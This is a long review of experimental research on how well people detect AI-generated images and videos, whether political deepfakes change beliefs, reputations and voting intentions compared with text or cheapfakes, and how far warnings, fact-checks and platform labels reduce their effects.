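How a synthetic clip is made appears to greatly affect how often people recognise it as synthetic. Sarfraz and colleagues' participants recognised 79% of clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had generated from a written description. They recognised 49% of "outpainted" clips, in which AI extends real footage beyond the edges of the original frame. However, the researchers largely used a different tool for each method and only six clips per method, so the differences may be due to the tools, or even to a few clips.

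Fakes can be harder to detect when they include real material. In a study by Cooke and colleagues, participants correctly judged 43.4% of clips that combined synthetic video with authentic sound, compared with 49% of clips in which both the video and the sound were synthetic.

Accuracy also varies with the subject, though less predictably. In Cooke and colleagues' test, people correctly classified 46.6% of images of human faces and 54.7% of landscapes. Among the real videos in Sarfraz and colleagues' study, nature clips were the hardest to identify, and participants mistook slightly more than half of them for AI. Knowing the person in the picture helps little, at least with still images. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) reports that participants could not tell red-carpet images of celebrities made with ChatGPT and the image generator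 DALL·E from genuine photographs.

Movement and sound give viewers more clues. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) found that people did no better than chance on still deepfake faces but outperformed detection programs on videos. Cooke and colleagues showed the same 30 clips with and without sound, and accuracy was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without. Participants chose between four answers for clips with sound and two for silent ones, so the two figures are not fully comparable. Many feeds mute videos by default, which removes the clues from sound.

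Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*, provide the best evidence on viewing conditions because they varied one at a time. They used face-swapped videos and assigned 180 people to each condition. People caught 73.3% of the fakes when they watched 12-second clips without distractions. They caught 65.3% when the clips lasted two seconds, 65.5% when heavy compression blurred the picture, and 67.4% when they had to count odd digits flashing on the screen while watching. All three changes made people worse at telling fakes from real videos. The drop with two-second clips is notable because people with unlimited time typically took only 2.8 seconds to answer.

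The effect of screen size on detection is still conjecture. Cooke and colleagues suggest that detection is harder on phones because people put less mental effort into what they watch there, but their participants had to use a computer. The blurred videos come closest to a test, because a small screen also hides fine detail.

People are probably also worse at spotting fakes whose content they agree with. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Dobber and colleagues in which people tended to accept political deepfakes that fitted their worldview. Most detection tests use cats, landscapes or unknown speakers, which few people take sides on, so they may overstate how well partisans would spot a fake that flatters their own party.

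### From the test to the feed

A viewer who misses 40% of the fakes in a test won't necessarily be deceived by 40% of the fakes in her feed. Tests differ from feeds in several ways, some of which make tests overestimate how often people are deceived and others underestimate it.

Researchers tell participants to look for fakes, but Lewis and colleagues measured what happens when they don't. They showed one group of British participants five genuine videos of the actor Tom Cruise, and another group four of these and a skilfully made deepfake. Afterwards, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said they had noticed something out of the ordinary. With about 360 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but most people who saw the deepfake did not notice it.

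The researchers told a third group that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else, partly because nearly half the group chose more than one video. Of those who chose a single video, roughly two in five chose correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing. People could partly tell the difference when they looked for it. Tests in which people are told to look for fakes therefore overstate how many they would catch while scrolling, and probably also how many genuine clips they would doubt.

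The usual half-and-half mixture of real and fake clips has a similar effect. When Josephs and colleagues cut the share of fakes from 50% to 20%, people caught 54.8% of them instead of 73.3%, the largest fall in the experiment. Their ability to tell fake clips from real ones hardly changed. They became more willing to answer "real", which is sensible when most clips are real but means they miss more fakes. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, so they could work out that fakes were rare. People scrolling a feed don't get that feedback, and news about deepfakes may lead them to expect more fakes instead.

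Other features of tests make people look worse at detection than they are. Researchers often choose convincing fakes on purpose. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found 54% accuracy with images that he had selected as difficult cases, which says little about how people handle Shrimp Jesus. (Selection can also work the other way: Josephs and colleagues removed badly flawed deepfakes, but also those that they could not distinguish from the original.)

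Tests also usually remove the caption, the account name and the comments, and don't let participants check other sources. These can expose a fake that looks perfect, although a false caption can make one more convincing. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, users work out together whether items are real, and *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) contrasts this with experiments in which people judge fixed items alone. Pooling judgments can help a good deal. In Josephs and colleagues' standard condition, the majority verdict was right for 84% of videos, and for 82% when fakes were rare. But *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) reports that combining ten judgments per video made the verdicts more stable but could not catch the manipulations that most people missed.

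Most tests also force a choice between "real" and "AI-generated". In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) let people answer "don't know" as well. They showed 365 people one of four versions of a seven-minute lecture on viruses, then asked whether they thought it had been digitally altered. Of those who saw the original recording, 14% said yes, 47% said no and 39% didn't know. Of those who saw a version with a synthetic face and voice, 54% said yes, 18% said no and 28% didn't know. The researchers made that version in 2023, so a current deepfake would probably fool more people. Forced choice overstates how many people are convinced that a fake is genuine, because undecided people have to guess and those who guess "real" are counted as fooled.

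A viewer can mistake an AI-generated video of a melting glacier for real footage without believing anything false about glaciers. In Wegmann and colleagues' experiment, people who watched deepfake versions of a lecture learned as much about viruses as people who watched the original, because the lecture was the same. Being unable to tell real videos from fake ones also doesn't make people believe whatever they see. Lewis and colleagues use a simple probability model to show that if a viewer can do no better than chance, watching a video shouldn't change her estimate of how likely it is to be fake. What she believes then depends on what she already thought about such videos and their sources.

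## Whether fabricated images and videos change what people believe

Researchers studying whether fakes persuade people have to measure more than detection, because a viewer can think a clip is real without changing her mind about anything. She may come to believe that the event in the clip happened, change her opinion of the person it shows, or act differently, for example by voting for someone else.

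A fake video's effect on votes can easily differ from its effect on beliefs. Suppose two people who previously voted for a mayor see a fake video of him pocketing a bribe. The first believes it but votes for him again because she likes the other candidate even less. The second thinks the video is probably fake, but trusts the mayor less after seeing it and stays home on election day. An experiment that measured only belief in the video would count the first voter as persuaded and the second as unaffected, though the mayor lost only the second voter's support at the polls.

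In many experiments, researchers ask people whether a video seems credible but don't directly measure whether they believe the event happened. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) argue in *Beyond Credibility* that researchers should measure the two separately, because people form beliefs partly from sources they know are unreliable, including television dramas.

### Comparing a fake with the same lie in writing

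Video may persuade better than text because it looks and sounds like the real world, which leads people to trust it more. Weikmann and colleagues describe this mental shortcut as the "realism heuristic".

To measure how much a fake video adds to a lie, researchers also need to test the same lie in writing. Suppose 10% of people who have seen nothing believe a mayor took a bribe, compared with 40% of those who read a false report of it and 43% of those who watch a fake video. The written report raises belief by 30 percentage points, and the video raises it by only 3 more. Researchers who tested only the video and a control group would find a 33-point effect, and most of their readers would attribute it to deepfakes.

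In one memory experiment, researchers showed people doctored photographs of a childhood ride in a hot-air balloon, and some of them came to remember a ride that had never happened. The researchers did not test a written version of the story. Ching and colleagues point out that when later researchers compared photographs with written narratives, the photographs were no better at creating false memories, possibly because people process a narrative more deeply.

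Most early research on deepfakes also failed to compare them with other forms of misinformation. Ching and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found only six that made this comparison. Two of the six found that deepfakes created no more false memories than text did. Two others, including Hameleers (2024), *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, found that people rated deepfakes no more credible than text. The other two found that people rated deepfakes as more credible and more vivid.

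Even these results are hard to interpret, since a deepfake may fail to persuade people only because it is poorly made. Only four of the 20 experimental studies in the review reported checking whether people found the deepfake believable, and some of the clips the reviewers could watch were quite poor. The review's search ended in April 2024, and several larger experiments have appeared since.

### Belief in the event

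The fullest comparison comes from Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. In autumn 2020 they ran two experiments on the same nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. In the first, they targeted Elizabeth Warren, a senator who had run for that year's Democratic presidential nomination. They filmed a professional Warren impersonator in a kitchen like the one in the senator's campaign videos, and worked with industry partners to turn the performances into deepfakes.

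To make the scandals sound plausible, the researchers modelled their scripts on real remarks by Democratic politicians caught on open microphones. According to Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, in one script Warren calls Joe Biden a paedophile, and in another she goes back on her position on student debt. Participants scrolled through a feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. For some, the feed also contained an invented scandal as a deepfake video, an audio clip or a text headline. Others saw a skit that openly identified the performer as an impersonator, a real attack advertisement against Warren, or no extra item.

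Format made almost no difference to whether people believed a fabricated political scandal. It deceived 42% of those who saw it as video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it as text, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. People who knew more about politics were no better at rejecting it in any format.

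Responses to the skit suggest that these figures overstate the fakes' effect. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Nieman Lab, gave slightly different rates of 47% for video, 48% for audio and 43% for text, along with 30% for the skit. Three in ten people were more confident than not that the scandal was real after watching an actress openly perform it. Presumably some weren't paying attention, some guessed, and some were already inclined to believe it of Warren. Compared with the skit, the fakes deceived an additional 13% to 18% of people, which is still a lot for one item in a feed.

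Later experiments have also mostly found that video has no general advantage, with an exception that has little to do with AI. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 US adults two false stories. One claimed that a missile had hit flight MH370, the Malaysian airliner that vanished in 2014, and the other that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky had agreed a peace deal. Participants saw each story as a mocked-up news article, with either text alone, an AI-generated still image, or a real video taken out of context.

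For MH370, people found all three versions equally credible. For Ukraine, they found the article with the real video more credible than the text alone, while the AI image had no clear advantage over text. Hameleers and van der Meer suggest that misplaced videos are especially plausible as evidence on polarising issues. The amount of available footage may matter just as much, since there are hours of genuine film of Putin and Zelensky and none of a missile hitting MH370. Two topics are too few to tell these explanations apart. A forger who has suitable old footage may have little need for AI, which is consistent with Chrysidis and colleagues' finding that most visual falsehoods on X were real recordings with misleading captions. However, the Hameleers and van der Meer experiment dates from December 2023, and image generators have improved a lot since then.

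False headlines might persuade more people when their pictures look realistic and support the headline. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, took 20 AI-generated pictures from a Reddit forum and wrote a false headline to match each one. They mixed these with 20 news photographs and their true headlines, on subjects such as animals, accidents and natural disasters, and showed them all to 212 people. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' belief averaged 4.14 for the false headlines and 4.81 for the true ones, a small gap. Belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point participants gave its picture for realism, and 0.29 points higher for each extra point they gave the picture for how strongly it supported the headline.

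Guo and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that advances in image generation will probably make people more susceptible to misinformation, because they did not randomly assign more and less realistic pictures of the same event. Participants rated each picture's realism before seeing its headline, so the headline can't have influenced that rating. But a picture of something far-fetched tends to look unreal, and people would doubt a headline about the same thing even without a picture, so realism and belief could be correlated even if the pictures didn't affect belief. The experiment also can't show how much belief the pictures added, because participants judged the headlines without pictures only after they had seen the pictures and learned which headlines were false.

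An Irish experiment offers slightly better evidence that quality matters. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could with easily available online tools. The 443 participants saw two true stories and one invented scandal about either Simon Harris, now Ireland's deputy prime minister, or the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald. After each story, participants reported whether they remembered the event.

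Taking all their measures together, Murphy and colleagues concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text. The memory results appear to favour video, especially good video, but they come from small groups. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text*, reports that 6% of those who read the scandal as text claimed to remember it, compared with 14% for audio or video made with free tools and 25% for a deepfake made with a paid service. If the researchers divided participants evenly among four formats, the 6% would be six or seven people.

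When asked to look for a fabricated story, between 76% and 78% of people in the Irish study picked out the invented one, Hedrih writes, but 33% also wrongly flagged the true story that every participant saw. General suspicion may therefore explain some of the correct answers.

*Confronting Misinformation Produced by Generative AI*, a synthesis by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), pools 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. People rated AI-generated text as more accurate and credible in the more recent studies than in earlier ones, while scepticism about visual misinformation, including deepfakes, had grown. If these trends continue, text could become more persuasive than video even as the videos improve, because viewers would distrust video more.

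### Plausibility and party

In their second experiment, Barari and colleagues told the same participants what to look for and asked them to separate the deepfakes from the genuine clips in a feed of eight news videos. They got 55% right overall, according to the earlier version of the paper that Nieman Lab quoted.

How many people recognised a deepfake depended on what it showed. Only 21% recognised a fake presidential debate clip in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation before the election. Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, told Washington University in St. Louis that people are less likely to believe an event the more controversial it is, which limits a deepfake's power to cause a scandal. Forgers would then have to trade damage for believability, but only if people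 have to believe a clip before it can do damage.

Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on the deepfakes but differed sharply on the real clips. In one, Barack Obama told the Russian president, near a microphone he thought was off, that he would have more flexibility after his own election. Half of the Republicans judged it authentic, compared with 20% of the Democrats. For a real clip of Trump urging people to take precautions against COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. In the earlier version of the paper, 87% of Democrats accepted a real clip of Trump getting the name of Apple's chief executive wrong, compared with 51% of Republicans.

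Barari and colleagues attribute these gaps to motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. Familiarity could produce a similar pattern. Republicans may have recognised the Obama clip because they had seen it more often, as conservative programmes had more reason to replay it. The researchers reply that all these events made headlines in both left- and right-leaning outlets. That only partly answers the objection, since an outlet can report an embarrassment once or replay it for years. Nieman Lab suggests that some partisans may instead have been judging whether a clip fairly represented the politician, regardless of what the question asked. A Democrat who remembered Trump playing down the pandemic might reject the COVID-19 clip as unrepresentative.

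Under all three explanations, partisans would reject real evidence even if no fakes were convincing. The Obama clip was genuine, widely reported and years old, yet it persuaded only half of the people whose side it helped.

### Opinion of the person shown

Experimental findings differ more on reputations than on belief. In Barari and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated Warren on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). In the earlier version of the paper, those who saw the deepfake rated her 4.5 points lower than those who saw no fake. The video lowered her rating by 2.9 points more than text did and 2.6 points more than audio did, but neither difference was statistically significant, so the researchers treated both as null results. The deepfake also did not do significantly more damage than the attack advertisement, a format that campaigns have used legally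 for decades.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. She exposed 2,085 people to fabricated evidence of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal involving an innocent politician. Fake videos substantially harmed his reputation, as shown by participants' attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, but text-only fakes did not. Whether the video was a deepfake or a "cheapfake" (made with ordinary editing) made no difference. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm, and in some cases removed it.

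The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the two sets of researchers emphasised different comparisons. The thermometer figures for Warren imply that the text headline lowered her rating by only about 1.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. If the Warren experiment were described the way Dan describes her own results, it would also show that a fake video harmed a politician and a text fake did not. The difference between the effects of video and text could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to about six points, which would be more than the whole measured effect of the video. So the experiment gives good evidence that video and text are about equally believable, but much weaker evidence that they do equal damage to a reputation.

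The choice of politician may explain much of what remains. Most Americans had a long-held opinion of Warren in 2020, and one more item in a feed could shift it only slightly. Weikmann and colleagues note that Dan's politician was fictitious. Participants knew nothing about him except what Dan showed them, which should make any accusation more powerful, including a written one, so it doesn't immediately explain why text failed. Readers of a headline about Warren can remember her face and voice, but a written accusation against a stranger may be too abstract to provoke much feeling without a video to supply them.

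The scandals also differed. Some involved sex, corruption or prejudice, which viewers can see on video, and seeing them may add something to a description. A politician changing her mind about student debt is no more shocking on video than in text. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test the same scandals, in both text and video, with both a famous politician and an invented one.

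In both experiments, though, AI added little to what older methods could do. A deepfake harmed Warren about as much as an attack advertisement did, and the cheapfakes in Dan's experiment worked as well as the deepfakes. AI could still matter a good deal by making such videos cheaper to produce.

The experiment by Weikmann and colleagues also tests Lucas's argument that people discount a damaging clip when they find it hard to believe. They showed 802 Austrians a Facebook post with a short video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a genuine interview about the importance of Christianity in Europe, with an accurate caption. The other three groups saw a caption falsely stating that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One of these groups saw the false caption with the genuine interview, another with a cheapfake that spliced in audio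 from other interviews, and the third with a deepfake in which a voice imitator made her appear to say that Christian refugees were particularly welcome.

The deepfake was the least credible of the four, about a point below the genuine post on a seven-point scale. It still changed people's answers about her:

| | Belief that she favours Christian refugees (1–7) | Rating of her integrity (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
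| Genuine video and caption | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine video, false caption | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake, false caption | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 4.01 | 3.54 |

Both the cheapfake and the deepfake increased the false belief by a statistically significant amount compared with the genuine post, but only the deepfake significantly lowered people's opinion of her integrity. Weikmann and colleagues found no sign that the effect on belief depended on how credible people found the video. They suggest that people remembered seeing and hearing her say the words, and that this memory outweighed their doubts.

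The effect was modest, however. Viewers of the deepfake moved on average from mild disagreement with the false statement to the exact middle of the scale, so they ended up unsure rather than convinced. The false caption alone accounts for most of that movement, and the difference between the caption and the deepfake was well within the margin of error. Some of the change may have been reasonable. Von der Leyen is a Christian Democrat who really had praised Christian values in the interview, so a viewer could decide that the clip was doctored and still think it somewhat more likely that she held such a view.

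Hameleers and three colleagues found a similar pattern with deepfakes of the American politician Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma. According to Petrova (2026) in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, people mostly disbelieved the clips but still thought worse of the politicians, and this effect had largely faded within a week. Viewers' opinions on the issues did not change.

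Emotion could explain how a deepfake damages someone's reputation even when viewers don't believe it. *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) combined 24 experiments with 20,685 participants from ten countries and found that deepfakes heightened people's emotions. UTSA, the university where Kang works, reports that this happened even though the deepfakes often failed to deceive. But Hameleers and van der Meer found no difference in emotional response between their text, image and video articles. They tested AI-generated stills and footage taken out of context, and a still of a peace deal may stir less emotion than a clip of a politician saying something vile.

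### Votes and other acts

These researchers asked people how they would vote, usually within minutes of showing them the fake, and did not observe anyone voting. Ching and colleagues found no deepfake research that followed real-life behaviour, and they cite a review of misinformation studies from 2016 to 2022 in which only 11% examined offline behaviour or even the intention to act offline.

In Ireland, Murphy and colleagues found that the fakes reduced people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20% in some cases. Hedrih gives higher figures for the scandal about Harris, with a 23% fall after the paid-service deepfake and a 31% fall, the largest, after the audio-only version. The scandal about McDonald had no effect on voting intentions in any format. The politician and story therefore mattered more than the format.

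*Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (June 2026), by Amacher, Banner and colleagues at Utah Valley University, makes a stronger claim about votes. The researchers asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure about federal housing assistance, showed each person a video arguing for or against it, and asked again. The video was either a real recording or an AI-generated counterpart. Participants did not know the study concerned AI until after they gave their second answer.

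After the researchers told participants that the video might be synthetic, 58.7% of those who had seen a synthetic one thought it was real, 16.4% correctly identified it, and the remaining quarter were unsure. These figures look less like successful deception when compared with the answers about the real videos, because people could not tell the two kinds apart and tended to answer "real" to both. Across both kinds, 19.3% of all answers were "deepfake". If about half the participants saw each kind, roughly 22% of those who saw a real video called it a deepfake, a larger share than among those who saw a synthetic one.

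Amacher and colleagues also found no significant difference in how much the real and synthetic videos changed people's opinions, and concluded that deepfakes influence voters as effectively as real media. But they measured only the size of each change, not its direction. If one voter moves from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale after watching a video and another moves from 5 to 4, average support for the measure stays the same, but the average absolute change is one point. People often give slightly different answers to the same question when asked twice, and the study had no group that answered twice without watching a video. Similar amounts of change could therefore mean that both kinds of video persuaded people equally, or that neither persuaded anyone.

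The study also had no text version, and its videos presented arguments about a policy, in matching real and synthetic versions, rather than depicting an invented scandal. An argument doesn't become weaker because the person making it is synthetic, so viewers who couldn't tell the difference were likely to respond similarly to both. Still, the result suggests that a campaign could replace human spokespeople with synthetic ones without losing much credibility, since viewers rated the speakers about equally trustworthy and knowledgeable.

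Sharing is the only behavior that deepfake researchers have often studied, though again mostly through stated intentions. One study in Ching and colleagues' review found that people were more likely to share deepfakes than cheapfakes or fake audio. The format could therefore matter even if it doesn't make a false claim more persuasive. If a false headline and a false video each convince 10% of the people who see them, but the video reaches three times as many people, it will mislead three times as many. Forced-exposure experiments don't measure this effect because they show each format to the same number of people.

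## Whether labels and warnings remove the effect of a fake

Legislators and platforms have mostly responded to deepfakes by trying to get them labelled. This assumes that people stop relying on a clip once they know it is fake. Experiments with clips of real politicians give some reason to doubt that, since viewers thought worse of the politician even when they found the clip hard to believe. But most of those viewers had only their own suspicions, whereas a label tells viewers outright that a clip is fake.

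### Continued influence

Psychologists call the effect that information still has on people's judgments after they learn it is false "continued influence." Suppose a local paper reports that an electrician's bad wiring burned down a bakery, then withdraws the story because its source made it up. A reader who accepts the withdrawal should have no more reason to suspect the electrician than she did before the fire. If she still won't hire him, the false report is still affecting her judgment.

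Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, describe a common explanation for why people keep relying on information after it has been corrected. People form a mental model of an event, including who did what and why. A correction can remove part of the model without replacing it, and people find the gap uncomfortable, so they fill it with whatever information they have, even if they know it is unreliable. On this account, the reader would find it easier to stop blaming the electrician if the newspaper also told her that lightning had started the fire.

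To measure how much a fake still influences viewers after a warning, researchers need a comparison group that never saw it. Learning that a man's filmed confession is fake removes one reason to think him guilty but doesn't show that he is innocent, so warned viewers should judge his guilt as they would have without the video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, point out that earlier experiments on deepfake warnings had compared only warned and unwarned viewers. Those experiments could show that a warning helped, but not whether it removed the fake's effect entirely.

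### A filmed confession

Clark and Lewandowsky ran three preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. In the first two, Americans read a short introduction to John Carter, a fictional local government official, and watched a one-minute video that seemed to show him, secretly filmed in a bar, admitting to taking a bribe. The researchers had filmed an actor and replaced his face with another actor's. A control group watched the original footage with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 marked "impossible to say".

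The first experiment, in November 2022, had 175 participants. Just before watching the deepfake, one group read that it had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Their average guilt rating was still 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. They also thought Carter was less suitable for public office.

The second experiment, in April 2023, had 275 participants. It added a group that saw the deepfake with no warning and another that read only a general warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". (Three further groups watched the real film.)

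| | Carter is guilty (−3 to +3) | The video is a deepfake (−3 to +3) | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 0.18 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47.1% |
| Control | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10.4% |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control group. The specific warning cut that effect by about 63%, to 0.91 points. Each of these groups had only 34 to 48 people, so the remaining effect could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.6 points. The first experiment gives a more precise estimate of 1.27 points, with a range of about 0.9 to 1.7.

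The general warning lowered the guilt rating almost as much as the specific one, but it did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake. It seems to have made them less sure of what they had seen, and it had a similar but weaker effect on people who watched the real film.

For the third experiment, in September 2024, the researchers used generative AI to make a two-minute clip of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. They showed either this clip or a real recording of the same script to 223 people in the UK. Of those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 87.5% concluded from the video that she had eaten meat. A specific warning cut this to 56%. The experiment had no control group, so the researchers compared the warned viewers' average rating of the influencer, 1.04, with the midpoint of the scale. This is weaker evidence, because people who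 had not heard the confession might not have rated her at the midpoint.

To check whether the video influenced warned participants only because they didn't believe the warning, Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, these 52 people gave an average guilt rating of 0.87. The equivalent group averaged 0.43 in the second experiment, where it included people who had seen either kind of warning, and 0.67 in the third. Across the three experiments, between 45% and 54% of these groups still cited what was said in the video as a reason for thinking the person guilty.

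Clark and Lewandowsky describe these people as knowing that the video was fake, which may be too strong, because they counted "maybe yes" answers together with "probably yes" and "definitely yes". Someone who is unsure whether a confession is fake has good reason to think the man somewhat more likely to be guilty. But if this uncertainty explained the whole result, people who accepted that the video was fake should have given lower guilt ratings than those who didn't. They did in the third experiment, averaging 0.67, which implies an average of about 1.6 for the other warned viewers. In the first experiment, however, their average rating was the same as that of the whole warned group.

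The attention check may also have inflated the effect. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the confession had to say afterwards where Carter had hidden the money, which he revealed in the last few seconds. The researchers excluded people who got this wrong, which probably removed anyone who took the warning seriously enough to stop listening.

Clark and Lewandowsky themselves raise a more serious difficulty. Carter doesn't exist, so participants had to imagine both that he was real and that the video of him was fake. They may have taken the confession as part of the story they were asked to judge, just as a film audience considers a character guilty of murder while knowing that an actor plays him. The researchers found no sign of this in the participants' written explanations, but say they can't rule it out.

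One of their results makes this explanation more plausible. People who saw the deepfake without a warning were undecided about whether it was fake (0.27), yet they rated Carter as more than "probably" guilty (2.14). Outside a story, someone who couldn't tell whether a confession was real would be unlikely to feel so sure of guilt. However, the researchers asked about guilt first, so many participants may not have considered whether the confession was fake until the next question.

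### Discrediting the witness

In two follow-up experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK, Spearing and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, tested whether a warning works better when viewers also have reason to distrust the person speaking. Participants read an account of a fictional hit-and-run, which included a statement by a local politician, Christian Whittaker, about the dangerous state of the road. All but the control group then watched a deepfake of a podcast interview in which a woman said she had seen Whittaker driving the car. The warning said that the video had been "flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was therefore "likely to be false".

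In the first experiment, the researchers gave the witness either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier studies had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. The warning again lowered guilt ratings, but they stayed above those of the control group. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, participants thought Whittaker more likely to be guilty when the witness had an Indian accent, and were less likely to think that video was fake. Spearing and colleagues suggest that British listeners were better at hearing flaws in a synthetic voice with a familiar accent.

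In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud. Judging by the test statistics, the warning lowered guilt ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations when she was introduced as the doctor and by about 0.3 when she was introduced as the fraudster. Fewer people had believed the fraudster to begin with, so the warning had less effect to remove. Together, the warning and the unfavourable introduction removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. In every group that saw the video, guilt ratings were at least one standard deviation above those of the control group.

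The groups were about six times as large as those in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the remaining effect. Spearing and colleagues think the effect may persist because the written account named no other suspect, which left a gap in participants' mental models. A version that named another driver would test this. The fictional frame is still a problem. When a story introduces a politician and then a witness who accuses him, readers may well expect the accusation to matter despite the warning. The warning was also hedged, and viewers told that a claim is "likely" to be false can reasonably keep some suspicion.

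### Fact-checks and reputations

Experiments with real politicians avoid the fictional frame because participants already know the person and can hold false beliefs about them. The best evidence on how long the damage lasts comes from *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), which covers the Pelosi and Buma experiments. Petrova reports that the researchers recruited more than 3,000 adults in the US and the Netherlands in 2021 and questioned them at the start, two days later and three days after that.

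Some participants saw a genuine political address, and others saw a deepfake in which the politician contradicted what they were known for. In one deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. In another, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech. The deepfakes damaged the politicians' reputations most among people who had liked them, partly because people who already disliked them had little room to think worse of them.

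After the video, some participants read a fact-check that refuted its statements point by point. This made them even less likely to believe the clip but did not repair the politician's reputation. Others read advice beforehand on how to question sources and spot fabricated news, which had almost no effect. Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning worked much better, perhaps because it mentioned deepfakes specifically and appeared just before the video. Among Americans, seeing the clip twice did further harm to the politician's reputation but did not make the claims more believable.

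In Dan's experiment, by contrast, a fact-check greatly reduced the harm. The two results are compatible if fact-checks repair only the damage that comes from believing a false claim. The politician in Dan's experiment was fictitious, so many participants probably believed in the scandal until they read the correction. Viewers of the Pelosi clip largely disbelieved it already, so their lower opinion of her didn't come mainly from a false belief about what she had said, and the fact-check had little to correct.

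Most of the damage faded within a week, which is reassuring for a well-known politician targeted by a single clip, whom voters will soon see again in ordinary news, but less so for a first-time candidate or a private citizen, about whom viewers may hear nothing else. Fading within a week also wouldn't help a politician whose opponents released the clip the day before an election, or kept showing it. Neither Clark and Lewandowsky nor Spearing and colleagues questioned participants again later, so nobody knows whether the effect on judgments of guilt fades too.

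### Labels in feeds

The warnings in these experiments were hard to miss. Spearing and colleagues showed theirs alone on the screen for at least five seconds. Platforms usually put a short line of text beside a post, and people scroll past it.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested labels closer to those platforms use. They distinguish process labels, which describe how content was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. In two experiments in late 2023, with 7,579 Americans in total, each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The post had either no label or a small banner under the image. Participants rated how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed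 the post's main claims.

Every label lowered belief, though not by much:

| Label | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" (first experiment) | −0.14 |
| "False" (first experiment) | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" (first experiment) | −0.27 |
| "Altered" and "Misleading" combined (second experiment) | −0.28 |
| "AI-Generated" and "Misleading" combined (second experiment) | −0.34 |

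A drop in belief of 0.25 standard deviations would mean that about 60% of people who saw no label believed the post more than the typical person who saw one. Labels that combined a process label with a harm warning had the largest effects, but these were no larger than the sum of the two separate effects, and possibly smaller.

The "AI-Generated" label barely changed what people said they would do with the post. Willingness to share fell by 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, and neither drop was statistically significant. People often share a post because it is funny or supports their side, and learning that AI made it needn't change that. In the first experiment, the labels that didn't mention AI did reduce willingness to share. In the second, the effects on engagement were smaller, and many were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the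 number of tests. The evidence that harm labels discourage sharing more than process labels therefore comes mostly from the first experiment.

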